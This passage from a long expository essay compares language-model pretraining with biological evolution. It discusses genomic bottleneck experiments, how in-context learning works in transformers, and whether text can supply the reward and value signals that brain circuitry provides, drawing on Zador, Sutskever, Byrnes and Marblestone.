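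However, the experiment's design made this result likely. It rewarded low error before learning, so nothing in it favoured fast learners. An outer loop that scores each network only after a period of learning might favour quite different starting points. The simulation in *Relocating Nonlinearity* was somewhat like this, and innate performance in it lagged behind what a learner could reach.

### Transfer to new tasks

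A bottleneck that kept only generic wiring should also help with tasks the genome was not trained on. Shuvaev and colleagues first tested transfer from digits to pictures of clothing, but the network with inherited weights learned somewhat more slowly than one with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspected that both tasks were too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

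Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. A network that inherited all nine layers of ordinary trained weights needed about one pass through the new data, compared with about 20 for a randomly initialized network. A network grown from the g-network did equally well, though it inherited 92 times fewer parameters.

The benefit of inheritance came from the early layers, which in an image network usually respond to simple features such as edges, while late layers respond to whole categories. With only the first layer inherited, the compressed version reached 50 per cent correct after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version after 4.8. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

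Compression also changed behaviour in a simulated running task. The task rewards a two-legged "cheetah" for moving forward fast, and ordinary training often produces odd solutions, such as tumbling or sliding upside down. With networks grown from a g-network, even at only 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran conventionally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much sooner than networks that had inherited uncompressed weights, whose tricks did not carry over to the stronger gravity.

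This is reasonable evidence that a bottleneck can favour what generalises, at least when the original task is rich enough. But it is far from being evidence about brains, because every compression in the study falls well short of the 17,000-fold gap between a genome and one bit per synapse. The researchers point out that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which would allow enormous compression in a large brain. But a g-network of that size is only just large enough to tell the neurons apart, and the wiring it produced might be useless.

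### What a small genome leaves out

A bottleneck limits how much evolution can pass on, but the deer mice and the digit recogniser both suggest that it can still pass on some content. Lack of space does not fully explain why no genome holds the kind of facts that a language model does, because a chemistry textbook would fit into 83 megabytes many times over.

The bigger obstacle is getting information into the genome. Natural selection works from a signal that carries very little information, which Zador describes as the number of offspring each individual produces. What a parent learns in its lifetime stays in its brain, so a useful behaviour can reach the genome only if chance variants favour it and their carriers leave more offspring over many generations. That is possible for burrow building, because the same kind of burrow stays useful for thousands of years, but not for the location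 of this year's fruit or the vocabulary of a language.

Shuvaev and colleagues' method avoids this obstacle. Their g-network trains directly on weights that the p-network has just learned, so each generation inherits what the previous one learned. They describe this as a biologically unrealistic form of Lamarckian evolution and say they used gradient descent for speed. They argue that the overall result still resembles Darwinian evolution, citing the Baldwin effect. But that effect copies nothing from the parent's brain and can take a very long time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a small genome can hold a skill, but provides much less evidence about how easily natural selection could produce such a genome.

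Pretraining has neither difficulty. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, using an error signal at every token, and the finished weights need no developmental process to turn them into a working network. This difference from evolution seems deeper than the difference in storage size. A language model 190 times smaller would fit in the storage capacity of a human genome, but it would still have acquired its contents in a way that no genome can.

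### What plays the bottleneck's part in pretraining

Zador compared inheritance with transfer learning, in which engineers take a network trained on one task as the starting point for another. He noted that engineers usually pass on all or most of the connection matrix, whereas an animal inherits only what fits in the genome. The same contrast applies to pretraining followed by post-training, which is transfer learning on a huge scale. But Zador, who made the best-known argument about the bottleneck, also gave Karpathy some support. In the same paper, he suggested that supervised learning in artificial networks could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution", because their training has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime of learning.

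Pretraining involves some compression. DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so it could not store all that text word for word and must rely to some extent on patterns. But this compression occurs as a single network learns from the text. Once trained, the network can be copied without passing through a bottleneck.

The code that builds and trains the model may be a closer match for the genome. Karpathy's nanochat has 8,000 lines and probably takes up a few hundred kilobytes. Developers revise such code and reuse it for the next model, whose weights normally start at random again. Turing made a similar comparison when he likened the structure of his child machine to hereditary material. If the code is the genome, then pretraining corresponds to growing up rather than to evolution. The weakness of this comparison is that training code contains almost no behaviour,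 and nothing like the burrow design that a newborn deer mouse has somewhere in its genes.

The programs that Gu and colleagues evolved to generate training data are a closer match to the genomic bottleneck. Anything a network learned from such a program had to pass through the program's code, and selection favored code that produced better results. But the programs gave networks only a modest head start.

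Developers could also add a bottleneck after pretraining. Shuvaev and colleagues cite work in which engineers deleted 90 per cent of a network's weights with very little loss of accuracy, so much of the 140 gigabytes may be dispensable. Karpathy's cognitive core would be a more drastic cut, to two gigabytes. He hopes it would remove facts and leave methods of thinking, much as the compressed image networks kept general features and the compressed cheetah network lost its tricks. Those results give his hope some support, but none of the networks handled language. A language model's facts and methods may not separate as neatly as the features of an image classifier, where it is fairly clear which layers hold the general ones.

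Zador thought that a machine would need a brain-like design to match human intelligence. He considered the comparison with aeroplanes, which Karpathy later used for his ghosts, and answered that a plane, unlike some birds, cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. He also wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Pretrained models have since far surpassed a four-year-old's language without a genomic bottleneck, so fluent language evidently does not require one. But they needed trillions of tokens, and Zador expected a bottleneck mainly to make learning rapid.

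## In-context learning and whether pretraining builds a learner

Karpathy's best defence of comparing pretraining with evolution was that pretraining stores facts in a network and also builds small circuits that let it learn from its prompt. If he is right, pretraining produces a learner, as evolution does, and it matters less that pretraining itself is slow. The comparison is weaker if a prompt only helps the network retrieve what it learned in pretraining.

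### GPT-3 and the made-up words

In 2020, Brown and colleagues called pretraining an outer loop and in-context learning an inner one, and pointed out that a text sometimes repeats the same small task several times, as a page of sums or a bilingual word list does. A network that works out the task from the first few lines will predict the later lines better, so next-token training can favour learning from context even though nobody designed it to.

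One of their tests used invented words. The prompt started with a human-written example, which defined "whatpu" as a small furry animal and gave a sentence about some very cute whatpus. After that, the researchers supplied only definitions, and GPT-3 wrote the sentences. By the time it reached "screeg", which meant to swing a sword at something, the prompt contained five worked examples. GPT-3 wrote a sentence that began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes" and ended with everyone going outside for ice cream.

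GPT-3 could only have learned the meaning of "screeg" from the prompt, because the researchers had made the word up. But to learn this one word, it relied on a great deal that it had learned in pretraining, such as roughly how English forms the past tense and that people might fight with swords for fun.

The researchers described a range of possibilities, from recognising a task from training to learning a skill from scratch. They thought tasks with invented or scrambled words were probably closer to learning from scratch, whereas a model must have learned to translate during pretraining. They added that it isn't even clear what people learn from scratch.

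GPT-3's trivia results suggest that some of the benefit of examples in the prompt comes from recognising the task. The model answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in one test with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one example, and 71.2 per cent with as many as the prompt would hold. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts. More likely, they showed it what sort of answer to give. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that a model acquires problem-solving knowledge in pretraining and that examples guide it to the right part of a very large space of possible outputs.

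Regression is harder to explain as recognition, because the right answer depends on a particular set of numbers that the model has probably never seen together. Amodei told Patel that an early model, given a list of house sizes and prices, continued the pattern: "Not great, but it does it". *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports a proper test, in which GPT-3 matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. GPT-3 also improved from one regression task to the next within a single prompt, apparently because it adjusted its initial predictions to suit the kind of task in the prompt.

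### How a network can learn without changing its weights

Suppose that a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and then the number 4, and the network has to supply the number that goes with 4. Linear regression looks for the multiplier w that makes the squared errors on the known pairs as small as possible:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pairs. One step of gradient descent, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives

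w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

For these pairs the sum is 3 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 15. With a step size of 0.4, w comes to 0.2 × 15 = 3, and the prediction for 4 is 12. (That step size suits these numbers exactly. With other pairs, one step would usually get closer to the answer without reaching it.)

The prediction for any new input x is w·x, which we can rewrite as

prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

In this form, each known answer yᵢ counts in proportion to how well its input xᵢ matches the new input. Attention layers, the distinctive part of the transformer networks behind most language models, do something very similar. They compare the current token with each earlier one and add up information from the earlier tokens, weighted by how well they match. A layer can therefore produce the result of a gradient descent step without computing w or changing its own weights.

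Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved this equivalence for a simplified attention layer in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). To check whether training would find the same solution, they trained a single layer on an endless supply of new regression problems, each with ten examples. Its error was identical to that of one gradient descent step. The error stayed the same when they averaged the trained weights with weights they had worked out by hand, after correcting for scale. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than any in its training. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps, and behaved like a faster variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

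This is strong evidence about small networks trained only on regression, but much weaker evidence about language models, whose training isn't set up as a series of regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their mechanism to explain only part of what larger transformers do. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi looked for the mechanism in LLaMa-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. The order of the examples affected in-context learning and actual gradient descent differently, and the two also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

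A more general result comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. Let a be the output of an attention layer when the network sees the prompt's examples, and a₀ its output when they are missing. The next layer multiplies this output by a matrix of weights, W. Now define a change to those weights:

ΔW = W(a − a₀)a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

Multiplying out shows that (W + ΔW)a₀ = Wa, so removing the examples and changing the weights by ΔW gives exactly the same output as leaving the examples in. The weight change is only a mathematical description of what the examples do, and the computer never makes it.

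The result is exact, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has learned anything useful. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Whether the implied change improves the network's answers depends on what pretraining has done to the weights. Their evidence on this again comes from linear functions, where the implied changes closely followed those of real training.

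Karpathy had research of this kind in mind when he disagreed with Patel about in-context learning. Patel had said that gradient descent produces in-context learning but is not the process by which it works, just as evolution produces an animal that learns by some other process. Karpathy thought that a model might well run "some funky gradient descent internally", though he stressed that nobody knows. The comparison with evolution doesn't depend on who is right. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that an inner learning procedure can differ from the outer one in its speed, its way of updating and its built-in preferences. The comparison does require an inner procedure that works on a wide range of new problems.

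### Why text favours learning from context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated why pretraining on text doesn't produce a network that only memorises. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight characters with their labels and then a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the labels. But in some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could instead copy its label from there.

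To see which method a network had adopted, the researchers tested it on two characters it had never seen, with four examples of each and the arbitrary labels 0 and 1. Memory couldn't help with this test, and guessing would get half the answers right. They also tested the network on familiar characters that weren't among the eight examples, which it could identify only from memory.

Burstier training data made networks better at using the examples and worse at remembering. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning also became stronger when a character had several possible labels but kept the same one within a sequence. Text has all these features. An unusual name may appear many times in one document and not at all in the next thousand, and many words change meaning with context.

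Most of the networks were good at either memorising characters or using the examples, but not both. They managed both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with the second most common appearing half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. The networks then memorised the common characters and relied on the examples for new ones. Architecture also mattered, because older recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the new characters.

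Similarly, Zador's fruit-eating animal inherits a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the groves are. Chan and colleagues found that gradient descent can produce this kind of division without selection among competing networks, storing what comes up often and leaving the rest to be learned in context. This similarity makes the comparison with evolution more convincing, at least as a comparison of results.

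Later work has found a related pattern in language models trained on text. It concerns induction heads, which are parts of an attention layer that find the previous appearance of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head will make "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on a billion tokens of web text and varied the share of passages that repeated a pair of neighbouring tokens. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair.

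They also found a formula for how many tokens a model has to read before these heads appear:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages in each update and C is the length of a passage in tokens. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, N is about 46 million, a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens that a modern model reads. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and size made no significant difference. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), repetition within the context made in-context learning appear four times sooner, but with too much repetition the network learned strategies that failed on data without it.

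Induction heads work by copying, which is a modest kind of learning, and they explain only part of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function vector heads, which condense a set of examples into a representation of the task, by disabling each kind in turn in 12 language models. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, provided that the main function vector heads stayed in place. Removing function vector heads made the models much worse at learning from examples. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, both kinds mattered about equally, so a study of only small models would have been misleading about large ones.

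*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's findings. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and lowered it sharply in one with 3 billion. But the task was to predict artificial sequences of tokens, which may mostly require looking back and copying, whereas Yin and Steinhardt used tasks in natural language. Their study also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads during training, and they speculate that copying helps a network reach the more abstract method.

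### How good the learner is

*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn something substantial from a prompt. Experts wrote its 1,899 tasks to require knowledge absent from pretraining, such as an unfamiliar system of rules or a new procedure. The prompt supplies that knowledge. The best model in the original test, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, though newer models may do much better.

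Missing information doesn't seem to explain the low score. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to something in the task or its context, usually an explicit statement. The contexts averaged about 10,000 tokens, well within what current models accept. Twelve existing methods for helping models learn from context gave limited gains over supplying the whole text.

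Pretraining seems to build a learner, but one whose abilities vary a lot from task to task. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network learned to predict six unfamiliar languages, which shows that an inner learner can be quite general when the outer loop trains it only to learn. Ordinary pretraining also rewards memory, because a model can often do well by recognising what it has seen before. People would also make mistakes after reading a new set of rules, so a score of 23.7 per cent is little evidence of how models compare with people unless people take the same test.

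### Bits stored per token

In-context learning often looks more intelligent than pretraining, and Patel suggested to Karpathy that the amount of information stored might explain why. His example was the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the model can store 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits per training token. When it reads a prompt, it keeps intermediate results for every token in a temporary store called the KV cache, which grows by about 320 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits, per token. That is roughly 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights provide for the training data.

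The arithmetic is right, but it compares storage rather than learning. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, naming one of them takes about 17 bits. The network computes the other 2.6 million bits cached for it from that token, the text before it, and its own weights. If an engineer deleted the cache, the network could rebuild it by reading the prompt again. The cache makes the text convenient to use, but it can't contain more information than the text and weights it came from.

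The pretraining figure is misleading in a different way. If Meta had trained the same model on twice as much text, the bits per token would have halved, even though the model would probably have known more. The figure also averages over tokens of very unequal value, including many repetitions of the same phrases. A fairer comparison would measure how much an average token improves the model's predictions of other text when the model trains on it and when it appears in the prompt.

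Karpathy's answer to Patel is easier to defend. He called the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training documents and compared the KV cache to working memory. A model answering questions about a book from memory is often roughly right, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its prompt. This difference in access holds whatever the ratio between the two stores. It also makes in-context learning seem more like consulting an open book than like a lifetime of learning.

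### Amodei's place between evolution and learning

In February 2026, Amodei described to Patel a scale that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. He placed pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning. Part of his reasoning was that trained models adapt very well within a context of a million tokens, however much text they needed at first. He said that some kinds of human learning have no exact counterpart in a model.

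A prompt does not change a model's weights, which seems to count against calling in-context learning a kind of long-term learning. This is less of a problem for the comparison with evolution, since nothing a zebra learns changes its genes either. But the zebra keeps what it has learned until it forgets or dies, while a model loses what it learned from a prompt when the prompt is gone. Reading a million tokens looks like long-term learning in quantity, but may be closer to remembering a phone number in duration. Amodei's placement of in-context learning between short-term and long-term learning is a reasonable compromise, but it puts quantity and duration on one scale.

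Papers disagree about which loop is inner and which is outer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reverses the labels in the GPT-3 paper, treating the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples as a guide to the outer one. It also calls in-context learning a "static form of metalearning", because the examples do not affect the weights.

Patel objected that developers still build separate training environments for particular programs. Amodei replied that these environments aim at broad generalisation, drawing on what he had seen in pretraining. He recalled that GPT-1 trained mostly on a narrow range of fiction, and that getting better at it didn't help much with other kinds of text. Generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to code and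 then to many other tasks.

If that happens, the environments will be part of the outer loop, as varied surroundings are in evolution, and their large number won't be evidence that models learn poorly. Researchers could test this by leaving some programs out of training and seeing whether models learn them faster as the number of other environments grows. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. A simpler reason to build environments for popular programs is that a skill in the weights is immediately available to every user, whereas a skill in the prompt takes up space and the model has to reread it each time. So the environments don't prove that in-context learning is poor, although the *CL-bench* scores suggest that in early 2026 it wasn't yet good enough to replace them.

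### Making in-context learning last

Chan and colleagues compare the context window to the hippocampus, which holds recent associations for a limited time, and the weights to the neocortex, which learns gradually from experience. Current language models have no routine way of moving anything from the context window to the weights. *Nested Learning* identifies this gap, and Karpathy's version of sleep would fill it.

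Dherin and colleagues' equation suggests that if examples in a prompt act like a change to the weights, engineers could calculate that change, save it, and discard the examples. But the change, ΔW, depends on the token that the network is currently processing, so the exact change is different at every position. In a simplified attention layer, most of it is the same at every position, because each token of the examples adds a fixed term to a running total and only the last step depends on the current token. For ordinary transformers, the researchers approximate the many changes with a single one, which they call a "thought patch", and present it as a way to compress prompts.

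The experiments used linear functions, a much simpler case than saving what a model learned during a week in someone's office. Each patch also preserves the effect of only one prompt, so lasting learning would have to combine thousands of patches without damaging the model's existing knowledge.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, networks that started out relying on the examples often shifted towards memory as the same characters kept recurring. A language model that kept storing its experience might likewise come to rely more on its memory than on the prompt, as Karpathy thought the coding agents did with nanochat.

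If developers find a reliable method, models will resemble evolved animals less than they do now, because a new copy could start with what earlier copies learned during deployment.

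## Reward circuitry and what text may not supply

Evolution gives an animal drives as well as the machinery to learn. Hunger, pain and fear make some outcomes good and others bad for it before it knows anything about the world. A network begins pretraining without such drives, so any substitute a language model needs has to come from human text or later training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, isn't sure that text is enough. In November 2025 he told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that pretraining is an attempt to fill the role of both evolution and a person's early years, but that evolution may have an advantage with emotions.

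### Rewards and value functions

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 for losing. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come, so it can guide the learner before the game is over. In Sutskever's example, a chess player who loses a piece knows straight away that the last move was bad, and so was whatever led up to it.

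Suppose, ignoring draws, that V(s) is the player's estimated chance of winning from position s. After each move, the learner can calculate

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new position and r is the reward for that move, which in chess is zero until the game ends. Say the player's chances are even until a blunder costs a rook, when they fall to 0.1. Then δ for the blunder is 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If the player goes on to lose, the values of δ for the whole game add up to −0.5, because the estimates in between cancel out, and four-fifths of that total falls on the one bad move. A learner without a value function has only the final zero, and has to blame every move equally for it.

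The same errors train the value function. If a certain kind of position keeps turning out worse than the learner estimated, δ is repeatedly negative there, and the learner lowers its estimate. The rewards have to come from somewhere else. A chess program gets them from the rules of chess, and an animal gets them from brain circuits that its genes largely specify.

Sutskever said that value functions don't play a prominent role in how developers train language models today. A model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and the grade for that solution applies equally to every step. Patel recalled DeepSeek's R1 paper giving a reason why value functions may be hard to learn, which is that possible attempts vary too widely to easily judge what a half-finished one is worth. Sutskever thought deep learning could do it. But he also said that anything one can do with a value function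 one can do without it, more slowly. If so, the lack of one could help explain why models need so many attempts, but it wouldn't prevent them from learning any skill.

### The man who took hours to choose a restaurant

Sutskever then described a man he had read about, who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on puzzles and tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hardcoded. Patel asked whether a model would pick this up implicitly in pretraining. Sutskever said it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious".

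He didn't name the patient, who was probably EVR, the subject of a 1985 report by Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises the case. At 35, EVR had surgery for a brain tumour, which left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. He had been prudent and responsible, but after the surgery he lost his job, his marriage and his money. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

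*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the original report at length. EVR could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing seating plans, menus and management. He would drive to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still could not choose. Despite warnings from family and friends, he also put all his savings into a business with a man who had been fired by a former employer, and went bankrupt. Sutskever's version gets the cause of the damage wrong and describes difficulty choosing socks rather than restaurants, but the pattern is the same.

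In Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, emotional signals mark options as promising or dangerous before a person has finished weighing them. According to *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, the hypothesis implies that choices become more random and less advantageous without these markers.

Researchers tested the idea by measuring skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so with emotional arousal. A 1990 study found weaker responses to emotional pictures in patients with this kind of damage than in other people. In the best-known experiment, the Iowa gambling task, players draw from four decks of cards. Two bad decks bring large gains but even larger losses, while two good decks bring small gains and smaller losses. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks and begin to sweat before drawing from a bad one. The patients kept choosing the bad decks and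 showed no such response beforehand.

Later findings are mixed, but they show that the patients still have emotions. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients reported sharp falls in negative feelings, and a later one in which patients reacted normally when experimenters induced various moods but had more negative feelings than usual overall. Irritability is a common result of the damage. In gambling experiments that Messimeris and colleagues review, patients rated their winnings as pleasant and showed normal bodily responses to them.

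The Iowa task is also hard to interpret. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes do badly on it too, and the task combines several difficulties, including decks that look good at first and turn bad later. When the link between a picture and its reward was fixed, damage to the area didn't significantly impair learning. EVR's hours of indecision are not typical either. Group studies have mostly found that patients' preferences vary more from one occasion to the next, but the effects are small, and Messimeris and colleagues say that the patients "can still make decisions readily".

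In 2005 Damasio and Antoine Bechara suggested that the area matters for the emotional response to the prospect of an event, such as losing money, and not for the response to the event itself. This reconciles some of the conflicting results. It also fits the idea of a value function better than Sutskever's description does, since a value function is an estimate made in advance. But it weakens his suggestion that the missing part was hardcoded. These patients' most consistent deficit is in revising learned values. In one experiment they kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. That points to damage in a system that learns values, and a language model might also be able to acquire such a system by learning.

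### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains the source of the brain's rewards by proposing that the brain has two parts. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random settings, much as a language model does before pretraining. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific rules set by the genes. It makes eating when hungry rewarding and pain unpleasant, and it can also trigger reactions directly. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as mostly hardwired and as the source of the goals and reward signals that shape learning in the rest of the brain.

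Under this division, EVR's injury was to the learning part, since the ventromedial prefrontal cortex belongs to it like the rest of the cortex. His steering part was presumably still producing rewards and punishments, while his cortex had become worse at anticipating them.

The division is also compatible with both sides of Karpathy and Patel's disagreement about what evolution passes on. A zebra foal's running or a deer mouse's burrowing could come largely from steering circuits, which need no practice, while the same animal's cortex learns about its surroundings from scratch.

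### How a genome can reward a concept the brain has yet to learn

It is easier to explain how evolution made people like certain smells than how it made them care so much about what others think of them. Sutskever told Patel that a genome can contain a recipe for connecting dopamine neurons, which are involved in reward, to the sensors for a good smell. But people have no sensor for reputation. The brain has to work out a person's social position from many pieces of information, using concepts it learned after birth. Sutskever called it a mystery how evolution made people care about the result.

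In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes illustrates why it is hard for genes to make the right social situations feel good. If the cortex learns everything from scratch, its knowledge consists of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some combination of entries encodes the fact that Jun has just told you that Xiu thinks you are cute. This ought to feel good, but no gene can specify that combination, because the entries for Jun and Xiu didn't exist until you met them.

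Sutskever had considered one solution, that the genome specifies a location in the brain and makes activity there rewarding. He rejected it because some children who have half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Patel made a similar point about people born blind. Other senses take over their visual cortex, but they presumably still want to be liked.

Byrnes's solution doesn't require the genome to know where a concept will end up. His simplest example is fear of spiders:

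1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to anything that skitters like a spider, and sets off a jolt of arousal.
2. The same reflex pulls attention to the spider, so that the cortex is now representing the spider and not, say, a daydream about Taylor Swift.
3. A predictor, probably in or near the amygdala, learns which patterns in the cortex go with the jolt.
4. From then on the predictor can trigger the reaction by itself when those patterns recur, for instance when someone says that there is a spider behind you.

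The genes have to specify only the detector, the reflex and the predictor. Training then links the predictor to the spider concept, wherever it is stored, and extends the fear to words and memories that the detector cannot recognise.

Other people's feelings are harder to account for because no detector senses them directly. Byrnes suggests that when you notice another person, your attention briefly leaves your own bodily sensations. If that person smiles, the smile activates your concept of pleasure, which you learned from your own experience, and this activates the predictor that normally tracks your own pleasure. The steering part then treats the signal as information about the other person. The predictor doesn't learn during these moments, so its response to another person's pleasure isn't trained away. Byrnes derives a drive for compassion from this mechanism, and also a wish for admiration,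 because the other person is often thinking about you at the time.

Byrnes considers the two-part division and the basic predictor "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and empathy, and calls his specific social drives speculative and oversimplified at best. In the online discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic asked why someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the predictor would learn a weak link between the two, but thought it would usually be too weak to notice and would disappear after a few harmless encounters with other bikes. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because it predicts an effect that people may not be able to detect.

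Even so, the account shows at least one workable way for a small genome to attach rewards to concepts it doesn't contain. The genome can supply rough examples and leave a learner to generalise from them.

### Marblestone's evolved loss functions

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks Byrnes has essentially answered Sutskever's question. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone*, that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the loss functions they train networks on, and that they like simple ones such as next-token prediction. He suspects that evolution built many complicated loss functions for different parts of the brain and made them switch on at different stages of development, creating a kind of curriculum.

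This gave Patel an answer to the objection he had raised with Karpathy, that the genome is too small for evolution to resemble pretraining. A reward function may take only one line of code, so a thousand of them, at 40 bytes a line, would take up about 40 kilobytes, compared with the 83 megabytes of human DNA that natural selection appears to preserve. The estimate is too low, because a line that refers to a skittering object works only if something else can detect one. Marblestone agreed that the steering part needs its own vision, hearing and touch, and he expects it to take up a lot of the relevant DNA.

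Marblestone offered some evidence from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify individual cells by the genes they use. The atlases show far more varied and specialised cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. This is what one would expect if the steering regions contained many separate built-in circuits, because cells need distinctive molecular tags for genes to wire particular pairs together without learning. A cortex that repeats one general design needs fewer types. But the atlases don't show how the cells connect or what they do, as Marblestone acknowledged, and he wants a complete map of the mouse brain to settle such questions.

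Marblestone's picture strengthens the comparison between a genome and the code that trains a model, because both contain the objectives for learning that happens later. He thinks the cortex may be a general prediction engine that can predict any part of its input from any other part, including what the steering part of the brain is about to do. A language model that has only been pretrained would then look rather like a cortex without the steering part, which is quite different from Karpathy's description of pretraining as "crappy evolution".

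### Where a language model's feedback comes from

The pretraining loss is a short formula that designers fix before training starts, and it treats every token the same way, whatever the text is about. It is part of the training program and is absent from the finished model. When the model answers a user's question, there is no true next token to compare its output with, so it computes no loss and its weights don't change. Training has given the model weights that predict well, but not necessarily a drive to predict well. An animal's steering circuits, in contrast, remain part of the animal and keep producing rewards throughout its life, including in situations that none of its ancestors faced.

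The rewards in post-training also come from outside the model, from human raters, reward models that imitate the raters, and programs that check answers. After training, the effects of these rewards remain in the model's weights and may include lasting tendencies, but the model normally no longer has a source of reward. Developers can run a reward model alongside a finished product to pick the best of several answers. This setup is a little closer to having a steering part, though the language model still doesn't learn from the choice.

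Sutskever also saw a difference in who chooses the rewards. He told Patel that developers often, without quite meaning to, base training tasks on the tests used to evaluate the model at release. He compared the resulting model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and isn't necessarily good at anything else. Human emotions are much less precise than a grader for programming problems. Sutskever thinks their simplicity is why they still work so well in a world very different from the one they evolved in, although he admits that hunger is a poor guide where food is abundant.

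### Whether text can supply human evaluations

A good argument supports Patel's suggestion that a value function could come from pretraining. People often write about how well things are going. Chess books point out blunders, novels describe the shame that follows an insult, and customers explain why a restaurant disappointed them. A network will predict such text better if it can work out how a person would judge the situation. Pretraining could therefore produce this ability without anyone designing for it, just as it produced GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

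Text also removes much of the difficulty that Byrnes set out to explain, because English has a word for the concept of cheating, while a genome has no label for it. An engineer who wants to reward a model for playing fair can describe fairness in words to a human rater or another model instead of having to find the concept among billions of weights.

Developers already rely on the evaluations that models absorb from text. They usually build a reward model by training a pretrained language model further on people's comparisons of answers. They also ask language models to grade answers directly, which Patel mentioned to Sutskever could be called a value function. These methods would make little sense if pretraining taught a network nothing about what people consider good. But their use doesn't show that the network's judgments are reliable, or that it can judge a half-finished task as well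 as a finished answer.

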